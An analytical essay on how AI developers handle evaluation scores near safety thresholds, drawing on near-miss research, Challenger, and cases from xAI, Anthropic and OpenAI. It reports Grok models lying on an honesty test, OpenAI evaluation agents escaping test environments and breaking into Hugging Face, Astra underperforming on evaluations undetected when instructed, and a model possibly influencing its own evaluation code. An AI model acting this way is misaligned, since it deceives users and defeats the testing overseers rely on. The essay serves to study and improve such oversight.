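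Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. They found this in scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

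An article from AIHA, a US association of workplace health specialists, says the research is "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. That is too strong, because the 2012 experiments produced both reactions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon accepts that a close call can make people either more or less likely to prepare for the next one. She also describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and then Fran. It found no evidence that people in South Carolina ignored warnings about Fran because Bertha had missed them, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily make people dismiss the next alarm.

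Organisations can learn from near misses, but they seem to do so selectively. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after near misses in recognised categories that people knew had caused accidents before, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. They may have missed the chance to learn from other near misses. This is discouraging for AI developers, who test for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that have little or no accident record.

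The researchers cite Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000 and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach to a short runway. The approach had worked before, and investigators concluded that it would probably have worked again on a longer runway. The earlier landings were therefore weak evidence that the approach was safe in general, because their success depended on how much runway was left.

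Even people who look for near misses can find them hard to interpret. In one month, surveillance equipment at four US airports detected no collisions between taxiing aircraft, but 40 occasions when two aircraft came within about three seconds of colliding. The rate was about 30 per 100,000 encounters in Memphis and five at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. The rates alone don't show whether Memphis was more dangerous or its pilots and controllers were more skilled at handling aircraft close together.

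### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The best-known case of an organisation misreading near misses is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one joint. Engineers had first found erosion on an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and found more on later flights. The design did not allow for any erosion, but every shuttle came back safely, and managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

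The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president. In an appendix to its 1986 report, he criticised an argument officials had used to justify flying. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

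Feynman objected that a safety factor is extra strength beyond what the expected load requires. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack appears one-third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The crack shows that the engineers have misunderstood something, and until they know what, they can't assume the next crack will stop at the same depth. The officials had correctly measured how close they came to disaster, but had no good reason to expect the same margin next time.

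They also made the mistake of leaving out the flights that had no damage. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. In the discussion, they compared only the earlier flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F (12°C to 24°C) and showed no clear pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on only three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and Challenger took off when the air temperature was 36°F (2°C).

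An AI developer that looks closely only at its failures would lose the same kind of information. To learn whether narrow passes share a feature, such as a low computing limit or one type of task, its staff have to compare them with failures and comfortable passes.

Challenger is a single case, and people remember it because it ended in disaster. Tinsley writes that near misses come before many, if not most, man-made disasters. But we can't infer from this how often a near miss leads to disaster, because investigators rarely study organisations that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm. Feynman's criticism holds regardless, since the argument for a safety factor of three would have been just as bad if Challenger had landed safely.

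### How far the findings apply to AI evaluations

None of these researchers observed people who evaluate AI models, whose work differs from a coach's in an important way. A coach risks losing one game out of many by either wrongly changing the line-up or wrongly keeping it. But for an AI developer, a false alarm and a missed danger can cause very different amounts of harm, so it may be right to treat narrow passes and narrow failures differently. A jump in the response at the cutoff therefore doesn't by itself show bias.

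Staff who apply stronger safeguards at 51 but not at 49 may also simply be following rules that the developer wrote before the test. Outcome bias would show up in the decisions the rules leave open, such as whether anybody checks for weak elicitation after a score of 49, or whether people respond to a 51 by searching for flaws in a test they would have trusted if the model had passed. The second reaction is the reverse of the coaches' behaviour, because it explains the failure away.

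Pressure to launch could lead an AI developer to do nothing, as NASA did. A football club under pressure instead wants to be seen to act, and dismissing the manager is the obvious way to do it. The finding that pressure makes clubs overreact to bad luck is therefore a poor guide to how an AI company will treat a narrow failure.

The research on near misses fits narrow passes better, though a near miss is an event and a test score is a measurement. A score of 49 doesn't show that something specific has gone wrong, as an eroded O-ring does, and the model may be safe. The reaction that Dillon and Tinsley observed could still be stronger with a score, because nothing visible happens to worry anyone. The wording of a report may also affect how people react. "The model did not reach the cutoff" and "the model came within one task of the cutoff" describe the same result, but the first presents it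 as a danger that did not occur and the second as one that almost did.

Evaluators also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Coaches find out within days how their next game went, and they were still biased, although experience and better data seem to have helped. An evaluator who passes a model at 49 may never find out whether it was dangerous, because they would usually see no catastrophe either way. However, a developer can have statisticians and outside experts review a result, while a coach often has to decide before the next game.

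Publishing the uncertainty in a score might not be enough to prevent the bias. Jedelhauser and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Andy Brownback and Michael Kuhn in which people punished others for bad luck even though they could see exactly how much effort and luck had gone into the result. A similar experiment on AI evaluation would be cheap to run. Researchers could give evaluators copies of the same test report, half with a score of 49 (a narrow pass) and half with 51 (a narrow fail), and ask how likely the model is to be dangerous and what further testing it needs. Adding a third group with a score of 40 would show whether evaluators treat a narrow pass as a warning or as no different from a comfortable one.

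## How have AI developers reacted to results close to a threshold?

In published cases, AI developers released the model after every narrow pass. After the clearest narrow failure, Anthropic looked at other evidence, judged that the model was below the threshold, and released it with the level of safeguards it already had. In three cases where developers could not rule out a danger, they strengthened safeguards without waiting for proof, and in one of these OpenAI also paused part of its own work. The cases are few, and most come from Anthropic, which publishes more of its cutoffs than its competitors do.

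### Grok 4.1 and the limit on lying

Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company deploys a model only if it lies on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Testers ask each question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, then ask separately what it believes. They count a lie when the model contradicts a consistent belief.

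According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4.1 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, lied on 49% of 1,000 questions. The standard error of that score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from 45.9% to 52.1%, which includes the 50% limit. If every rate seemed equally likely before the test, there was about a 26% chance that the true rate was 50% or higher. Because xAI rounded the score to two decimal places, that chance could be anywhere from 17% to 38%. If some of the questions are related, the interval is wider.

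How xAI counts lies also matters this close to the limit. It counts an answer as honest when the model has no consistent belief about the question. If that was true of 20 of the 1,000 questions, Grok lied on half of the remaining 980.

xAI released the model without publishing an interval or mentioning a limit. The framework quoted above dates from 30 December 2025, six weeks after the model card, which refers to an earlier framework. The company may therefore have worded the limit differently when it made the decision.

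The increase from the previous model was more worrying than the narrow pass. Grok 4 had lied on 43% of the questions, and the new model's rate was six points higher. That rise is about 2.7 standard errors, and noise would produce a change that large less than 1% of the time. xAI wrote that honesty training reduces lying. Under a limit of 50%, it did not have to explain why the new model lied more than the old one, and it did not do so.

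Later scores are hard to compare with these because xAI changed the test twice, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Reported in | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | "Modified" MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
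| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

In April, xAI described Grok 4.20 as significantly more honest than Grok 4. It compared the new model's 27% with the same 43% it had reported for Grok 4 in November, left out Grok 4.1's 49%, and did not explain how it had modified the test. In August it explained that the modified test, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That change seems reasonable, and it may mean the original 49% overstated Grok 4.1's dishonesty. But neither card gives a score for Grok 4.1 on a newer version of the test, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was well below the limit or over it.

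A limit of one in two would also be nearly useless on the new scale. xAI found that Grok 4.6 lied almost three times as often as Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.6 would still pass by 48 percentage points.

xAI's other numerical limit is an answer rate below 5% on restricted biology and chemistry requests. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests sent directly, but 20% of those that came with a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. The xAI framework does not specify which kind of request the limit covers. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so its answer rates could be lower than these figures.

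### Claude Opus 4.5's biology trial

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the company's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The model already had Level 3 protections, and Anthropic had to decide whether it needed Level 4. In biology, the Level 4 threshold was the ability to make a second-tier state's bioweapons programme as sophisticated and successful as a first-tier one.

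Anthropic can't measure that directly, so it asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had the model's help, and a control group had only the internet. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), meeting either of two preregistered cutoffs would have been an important sign of greater capability: an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

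| Model | Average score | Ratio to control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Cutoff | | above 2 | below 4.5 |

Anthropic's written account doesn't give a confidence interval or the number of participants. For illustration, if each group had ten people and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the ratio would be about 0.3, ten times the gap between 1.97 and 2. With 100 people in each group, it would still be about three times the gap.

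A ratio also depends on how well the control group does. The control group's average works out at about 0.34, and if it had been half a percentage point lower, Opus 4.5 would have reached the cutoff. Both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days for the task, while those in the Opus 4 trial had two, so the two models' results are harder to compare.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 with Level 3 protections. The company argued that its cutoffs were "highly conservative", because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable and participants' protocols still averaged almost six critical failures. This is a good reason to doubt that a model just past the cutoff would be dangerous. However, a few protocols could be much better than the average, and an attacker needs only one that works.

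The company admitted that ruling out the threshold was "less clear" than it would like, partly because it had limited knowledge of how state weapons programmes work. It reported that an outside expert had, for the first time, found some of a model's ideas for enhanced biological threats credible. In response, it promised more work on threat models, tests and safeguards, and asked more virologists for feedback on the trial.

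Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports slightly lower scores and slightly more critical errors than Opus 4.5 in the same kind of trial, but better results across the company's other biology tests. In one set of six computational biology tasks, Opus 4.6 crossed the lower cutoffs on all six, up from three for Opus 4.5. The small drop in the trial may therefore have been noise, which would suggest that Opus 4.5's 1.97 was noisy too.

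Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, low enough to cross the cutoff of 4.5, according to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's system card for that model. Anthropic still judged Mythos Preview to be below the next biology threshold, which by then concerned novel weapons. In the June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

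Anthropic treated the fact that Opus 4.5 stayed short of the cutoffs as evidence that the model was below the threshold. Mythos Preview crossed one of the cutoffs, and the company concluded on other grounds that it was below the threshold too. Both conclusions could be right, since Anthropic had said in advance that it might revise the cutoffs. But if results on either side of the cutoffs led to the same decision, the cutoffs had little influence on it.

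### A narrow failure by the same model

Opus 4.5 also narrowly failed a test of AI research. A model would reach Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely. One of Anthropic's tests was a set of small research tasks, some based on projects its staff had worked on. A score below 0.6 would rule out the ability, and a higher score would require closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

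Anthropic gives no confidence interval for this score either. If the tasks were independent and each was marked right or wrong, Anthropic would need roughly 57,000 of them to distinguish a true rate of 0.604 from 0.6 with 95% confidence. The test allows partial credit, which could reduce that number, but no realistic set of research tasks would be large enough.

Anthropic looked more closely, as its rule required. It asked 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users of its coding tool Claude Code, to spend more than two hours each judging whether the model could do their work. Half said it at least doubled their productivity, and two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. None believed the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic agreed and released the model with Level 3 protections.

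Anthropic also found it noteworthy that the model had "just barely reached" its cutoffs and not greatly exceeded them. That is a sensible reading of 0.604, which is hardly more alarming than 0.596, but by the same reasoning, 1.97 in the biology trial was hardly more reassuring than 2.03. Anthropic made this argument explicitly only where it favoured release, though it partly acknowledged the same point when it admitted doubts about biology.

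The description also doesn't fit all of the results. In another set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 sped up the training of a small language model 16.5 times, against a cutoff of four, and a piece of low-level code 252 times, against a cutoff of 100. These tasks are short, and Anthropic argued that a junior researcher's job depends on weeks of self-directed work and collaboration. That argument would apply equally to a model that exceeded every cutoff by a wide margin, so it depended little on the result being close.

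Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 hard programming tasks that Anthropic used for a lower checkpoint, just short of the cutoff of half. The choice of tasks alone gives that score a standard error of about seven percentage points, so noise could have reversed this pass too.

Crossing the research threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that the risk from a model pursuing its own goals was acceptably low. Anthropic's most useful response to the narrow failure was to promise a report making that argument for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The company said this would let it avoid difficult decisions about borderline cases.

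### Claude Opus 4.6's staff survey

Opus 4.6 tested that promise in February 2026. By then, the automated research tests were no longer useful, because the model exceeded most of the cutoffs. The margin could depend on elicitation. In the low-level code task, the model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard tools and a 427-fold speed-up with experimental ones. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours, so the choice of tools determined whether the model reached that mark.

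Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. It had set no cutoff in advance, but expected many staff to say yes if the model was over the threshold.

Anthropic reports that 11 of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. The company then contacted the five whose answers implied more risk. It says each of them had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic gave the final result as none out of 16.

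The survey had only 16 respondents, so it was imprecise even before anyone changed an answer. Five answered positively, which is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 59%. After the follow-up, none did. Anthropic had a good reason to ask some respondents again, because several had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. But the other 11 could also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds, and because nobody asked them again, the follow-up could only make the model look less capable.

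METR examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue. Staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey, though the summaries METR saw gave no reason to suspect strong pressure. METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question a second time. It wrote that it would have been more accurate to report that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not given a direct answer.

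METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

It also doubted that staff could judge this well, since its own trials had shown how hard it is to accurately estimate AI's effect on people's work. The survey's wording may also have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. The survey said it would help decide whether Level 4 applied, and a heading above the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

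METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research while people still chose the research's overall direction.

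Anthropic described a "gray zone" in which the distance to the threshold was unclear, and it expected models to cross the threshold soon. On 10 February, as promised, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Opus 4.6 already had Level 3 security, the other requirement for a model over the threshold. A mistake about the survey would so have had little effect on the safeguards, provided the sabotage report was sound.

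In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but the process was "breaking down". Anthropic rewrote its policy the same month and moved away from thresholds of this kind. Anthropic also disclosed in the card that staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that ran the model's own evaluations. It saw no sign that the model had interfered, but acknowledged that a future model could influence its own results this way.

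### OpenAI's warning about biology

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have taken them over its High threshold. It did not say how close they were. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined the four tests OpenAI had reported for its model o3. On three of them, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts, and OpenAI considered the fourth nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what score would have put it above.

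Without a cutoff, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether this was a narrow pass or a failure that the company had interpreted generously. OpenAI did, however, begin to act on its own warning before it classified any model as High in biology. By its own account a year later, it set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security.

OpenAI used those preparations in July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software. It treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary.

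OpenAI's response does not look like an overreaction, because it still launched the agent and the extra safeguards covered only a narrow set of topics. The decision was also consistent with its warning three months earlier, since the agent gave a capable model more tools. If it was a false alarm, it mainly hurt users whose legitimate biology or chemistry questions were blocked.

### Claude Opus 4

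Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections in May 2025. The threshold for those protections was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic has since explained that better scores on its evaluations meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could give such help.

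Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not shown why the two models fell on different sides of the threshold. Anthropic mentioned cutoffs for many tests but mostly did not say what the cutoffs meant or which tests the decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this did not establish that Sonnet 4 was safe.

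Later results suggest that, at worst, Anthropic introduced the protections for Opus 4 early. To decide whether a model needed Level 3, Anthropic used long tasks on obtaining, designing and synthesising viruses. It took scores below 50% as ruling the danger out and scores above 80% as indicating that it was present. About six months after Opus 4, Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% and 91.2% on two versions of these tasks. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.1 scored 42.9% on a separate virology test, almost double the human expert average of 22.1%.

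These scores do not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous, because they come from later models and good results on written tests may not translate into success in a laboratory. But waiting for clear evidence would have spared Anthropic the protections for only a few months. The protections also caused little inconvenience for most users, because the deployment measures targeted a narrow set of weapons-related tasks.

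### OpenAI's partial pause on Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has no numerical cutoff. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced the finding the next day without publishing any scores.

OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began to monitor Astra in every setting where the model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are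 expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but it is unclear how much of that was a response to Astra's results. In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. In August, OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The company had also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and restarted it on 28 August.

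News coverage soon confused "not ruled out" with "shown". On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI didn't reach that conclusion until 1 September. Fortune also reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns.

By September, the evidence no longer looked borderline. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. The August finding seems to have been uncertain because testing had only just begun, not because Astra's ability was close to the threshold. The rating still required some judgement,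 because OpenAI's definition refers to "many" systems and its published examples cover only a few programs. AISI's December tests support the rating, as Astra broke into the hardened Zero Energy network in every attempt it finished.

The pause was therefore not a false alarm. That alone doesn't prove it was a good decision, since judging it by the later result would be outcome bias. The better argument is that on 7 August OpenAI already had strong early results, a definition that described very severe harm, and work in progress under controls that it considered too weak for a Critical model. It also limited the disruption by letting work continue where the new controls were in place. Astra was released on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

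One argument against pausing alone is that a company loses ground to less careful competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. The objection about competitors would matter more if OpenAI had stopped all development for a long period.

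Another drawback affected people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. Since Astra did meet the threshold, this drawback came from the threshold's requirements and not from acting early.

OpenAI may instead have acted too late. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* pointed out that OpenAI's evaluation agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but Astra was already capable enough to raise the question of whether it was Critical while some work on it did not meet the new controls. Testing earlier in training might have allowed the company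 to put those controls in place before the model became that capable.

OpenAI's other tests of Astra are also a reason to trust future narrow passes less. When instructed to, Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected, and OpenAI found its written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. There was no evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed in its capability tests, and its high scores make that unlikely. But if a later model scored just below a cutoff, testers could not rely on its written reasoning to show that it had performed as well as it could.

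### Close results without published cutoffs

Outsiders can't tell whether a result was narrow if the developer doesn't publish a cutoff. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the most difficult stages. Stein-Perlman found that the company had shared the results of six multiple-choice tests, without comparing them with human performance or indicating what results would have changed its conclusion. The model could have been far below the company's threshold or very close to it.

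The score can depend heavily on how a company reports it. On the only AI research test in that assessment, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then about 0.72 once it allowed the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman also describes a set of Meta's cyber tests on which other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. In both cases, testing the same model differently changed the score by much more than any of the narrow margins above. A comfortable pass may be less reliable than a narrow one if the developer made less effort to bring out the model's abilities.

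xAI's August 2026 card has the opposite gap, with scores and a verdict but no cutoffs to compare them with. It places Grok 4.6 below the company's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. The model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which human experts average about 22%, but xAI did not state what score would have been too high.

The publicly known cases are a poor sample of how developers handle close results. A company that doesn't publish precise cutoffs and scores appears to have no close decisions, so companies that do publish them are more exposed to criticism. Anthropic accounts for most of the examples partly because outsiders can check its numbers. The cases also don't show how often developers repeat a disappointing test, change its settings or delay a model without announcing it.

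If scores fell just on the safe side of cutoffs more often than just on the unsafe side, that might indicate that developers adjust tests until their models pass. Checking for this would take many more results than the four close scores here that have a numerical cutoff. Three of those were passes (Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate, and Opus 4.5's ratio in the biology trial and its result on the programming tasks) and one was a failure (Opus 4.5's 0.604 on AI research). If each side were equally likely, at least three of four scores would fall on the safe side 31% of the time.

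## When is it right to treat narrow passes and narrow failures differently?

Missing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one rarely do equal harm. If missing a dangerous model would do far more, a developer should act even when the probability of danger is fairly low. That is a good reason to set the cutoff at a lower score, but it doesn't justify treating a score of 51 as an emergency and 49 as reassuring when the cutoff is 50.

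### The cost rule

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to add strong safeguards to a model that has probability *p* of being dangerous. Adding them is a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving them out is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost of not acting is $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. The developer should act when the second cost is larger, which is when

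$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. A worked example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* rates the harm of an unneeded treatment at 5, of a treated disease at 15, and of an undetected disease at 95. Missing the disease therefore adds 80 to the harm, because the patient would have suffered 15 even with treatment. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 5/85, or about 6%. Similarly, if an AI developer's safeguards would prevent only half of the harm from a dangerous model, the developer has to count only that half as the harm of leaving them out.

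In the 100-question example, where the developer starts from even odds, the chance of danger is 40% after a score of 49 and 60% after 51. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when the chance of danger is above 50%, so the cutoff is 50. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The chance of danger is 8% after a score of 44 and 12% after 45, so the cutoff drops to 45.

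| Cost of a missed danger | Act above | Cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 50 | 13% | 18% |
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% | 45 | 2% | 54% |
| 99 times a false alarm | 1% | 39 | under 0.1% | 90% |

If clearing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as flagging a safe one, lowering the cutoff from 50 to 45 halves the expected harm from mistakes, even though the developer then flags more than half of the safe models. If it is 99 times as bad, the developer flags nearly all of the safe models, and the test hardly affects the decision.

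The right cutoff also depends on what the developer believed before the test. If the developer had thought the model had only a 10% chance of being dangerous, the cutoff at nine to one would go back up to 50.

Nobody knows the costs precisely. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm from AI misuse by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each would do. For cybercrime, they start from an estimated $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. In the 100-question example, a tenfold error in the cost ratio would move the cutoff by about six questions, much more than the gap between scores of 49 and 51.

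The expected harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a factor that is lower for access limited to trusted users and can be higher for published weights. The same score could therefore justify a limited release but not an open one.

Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than the expected number of deaths would suggest. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. They recommend a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

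### What unequal costs justify

With the cutoff at 45, scores of 49 and 51 lead to the same action. The developer now treats 44 and 45 differently, but this matters less than it seems because, at either score, taking the action assigned to the other would raise the expected loss by less than a fifth of the loss from one false alarm. A sudden change in action is reasonable when the choice is yes-or-no and the two options are about equally good at the cutoff.

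However harmful a missed danger would be, it does not justify a sudden change in belief at the cutoff. A developer that keeps the cutoff at 50 and says it is being cautious because the stakes are high contradicts itself when it treats a score of 49 as safe. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance of danger is enough to call for action, and a 40% chance is four times that level.

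A second reason for unequal treatment is that capability tests tend to err in one direction. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing as a search for the most dangerous thing an AI system can do. They assume that a test never makes a system look more dangerous than it is, so the result is a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the probability of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold is

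$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - e^{-rd}$$

where *d* is how far the system is above the threshold and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. When *rd* is 1, testers detect the crossing 63% of the time. For a system only a tenth as far above the threshold, they detect it less than 10% of the time.

Where Bova and colleagues' model roughly holds, a narrow pass deserves more suspicion than a narrow failure, though real tests can also overstate ability.

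### When more testing is worth its cost

More testing is valuable only if it could change the decision. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this idea to medicine, using two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth its cost and risk only between the two.

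The table below applies this idea to a developer that could ask 100 new, independent questions before deciding. A missed danger is again nine times as harmful as a false alarm. The last column shows how much the extra questions would reduce the expected harm from mistakes, as a share of the harm from one false alarm.

| First score | Probability of danger | Decision without more testing | Value of 100 more questions |
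|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | Don't act | 0.06 |
| 44 | 8% | Don't act | 0.48 |
| 45 | 12% | Act | 0.58 |
| 49 | 40% | Act | 0.22 |
| 51 | 60% | Act | 0.10 |
| 60 | 98% | Act | under 0.01 |

Extra questions are most valuable near the cutoff because their results are most likely to change the developer's decision there. After a score of 60, almost no second result would persuade it to leave out the safeguards. If the extra questions and the delay they cause are together a tenth as burdensome as a false alarm, they are worth asking after any first score from 41 to 50. A developer that investigates only its failures would therefore miss the passing scores from 41 to 44.

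The kind of test can matter more than its length. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures the strength of a result by how much it changes the odds of danger. Suppose that testers acting as attackers can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt would then divide the odds of danger by nine. After a score of 49, that would reduce the probability of danger from 40% to 7%, low enough not to act. If the same attack also worked on 85% of safe models, a failed attempt would reduce the probability only to 31%.

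Kaur calculates that if dangerous models gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers in a row on a fixed set of prompts to provide as much evidence as the first attack. These rates are illustrative, and testers seldom know how often an attack works on safe models.

Some tests also take too long. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biology, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

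### What false alarms cost

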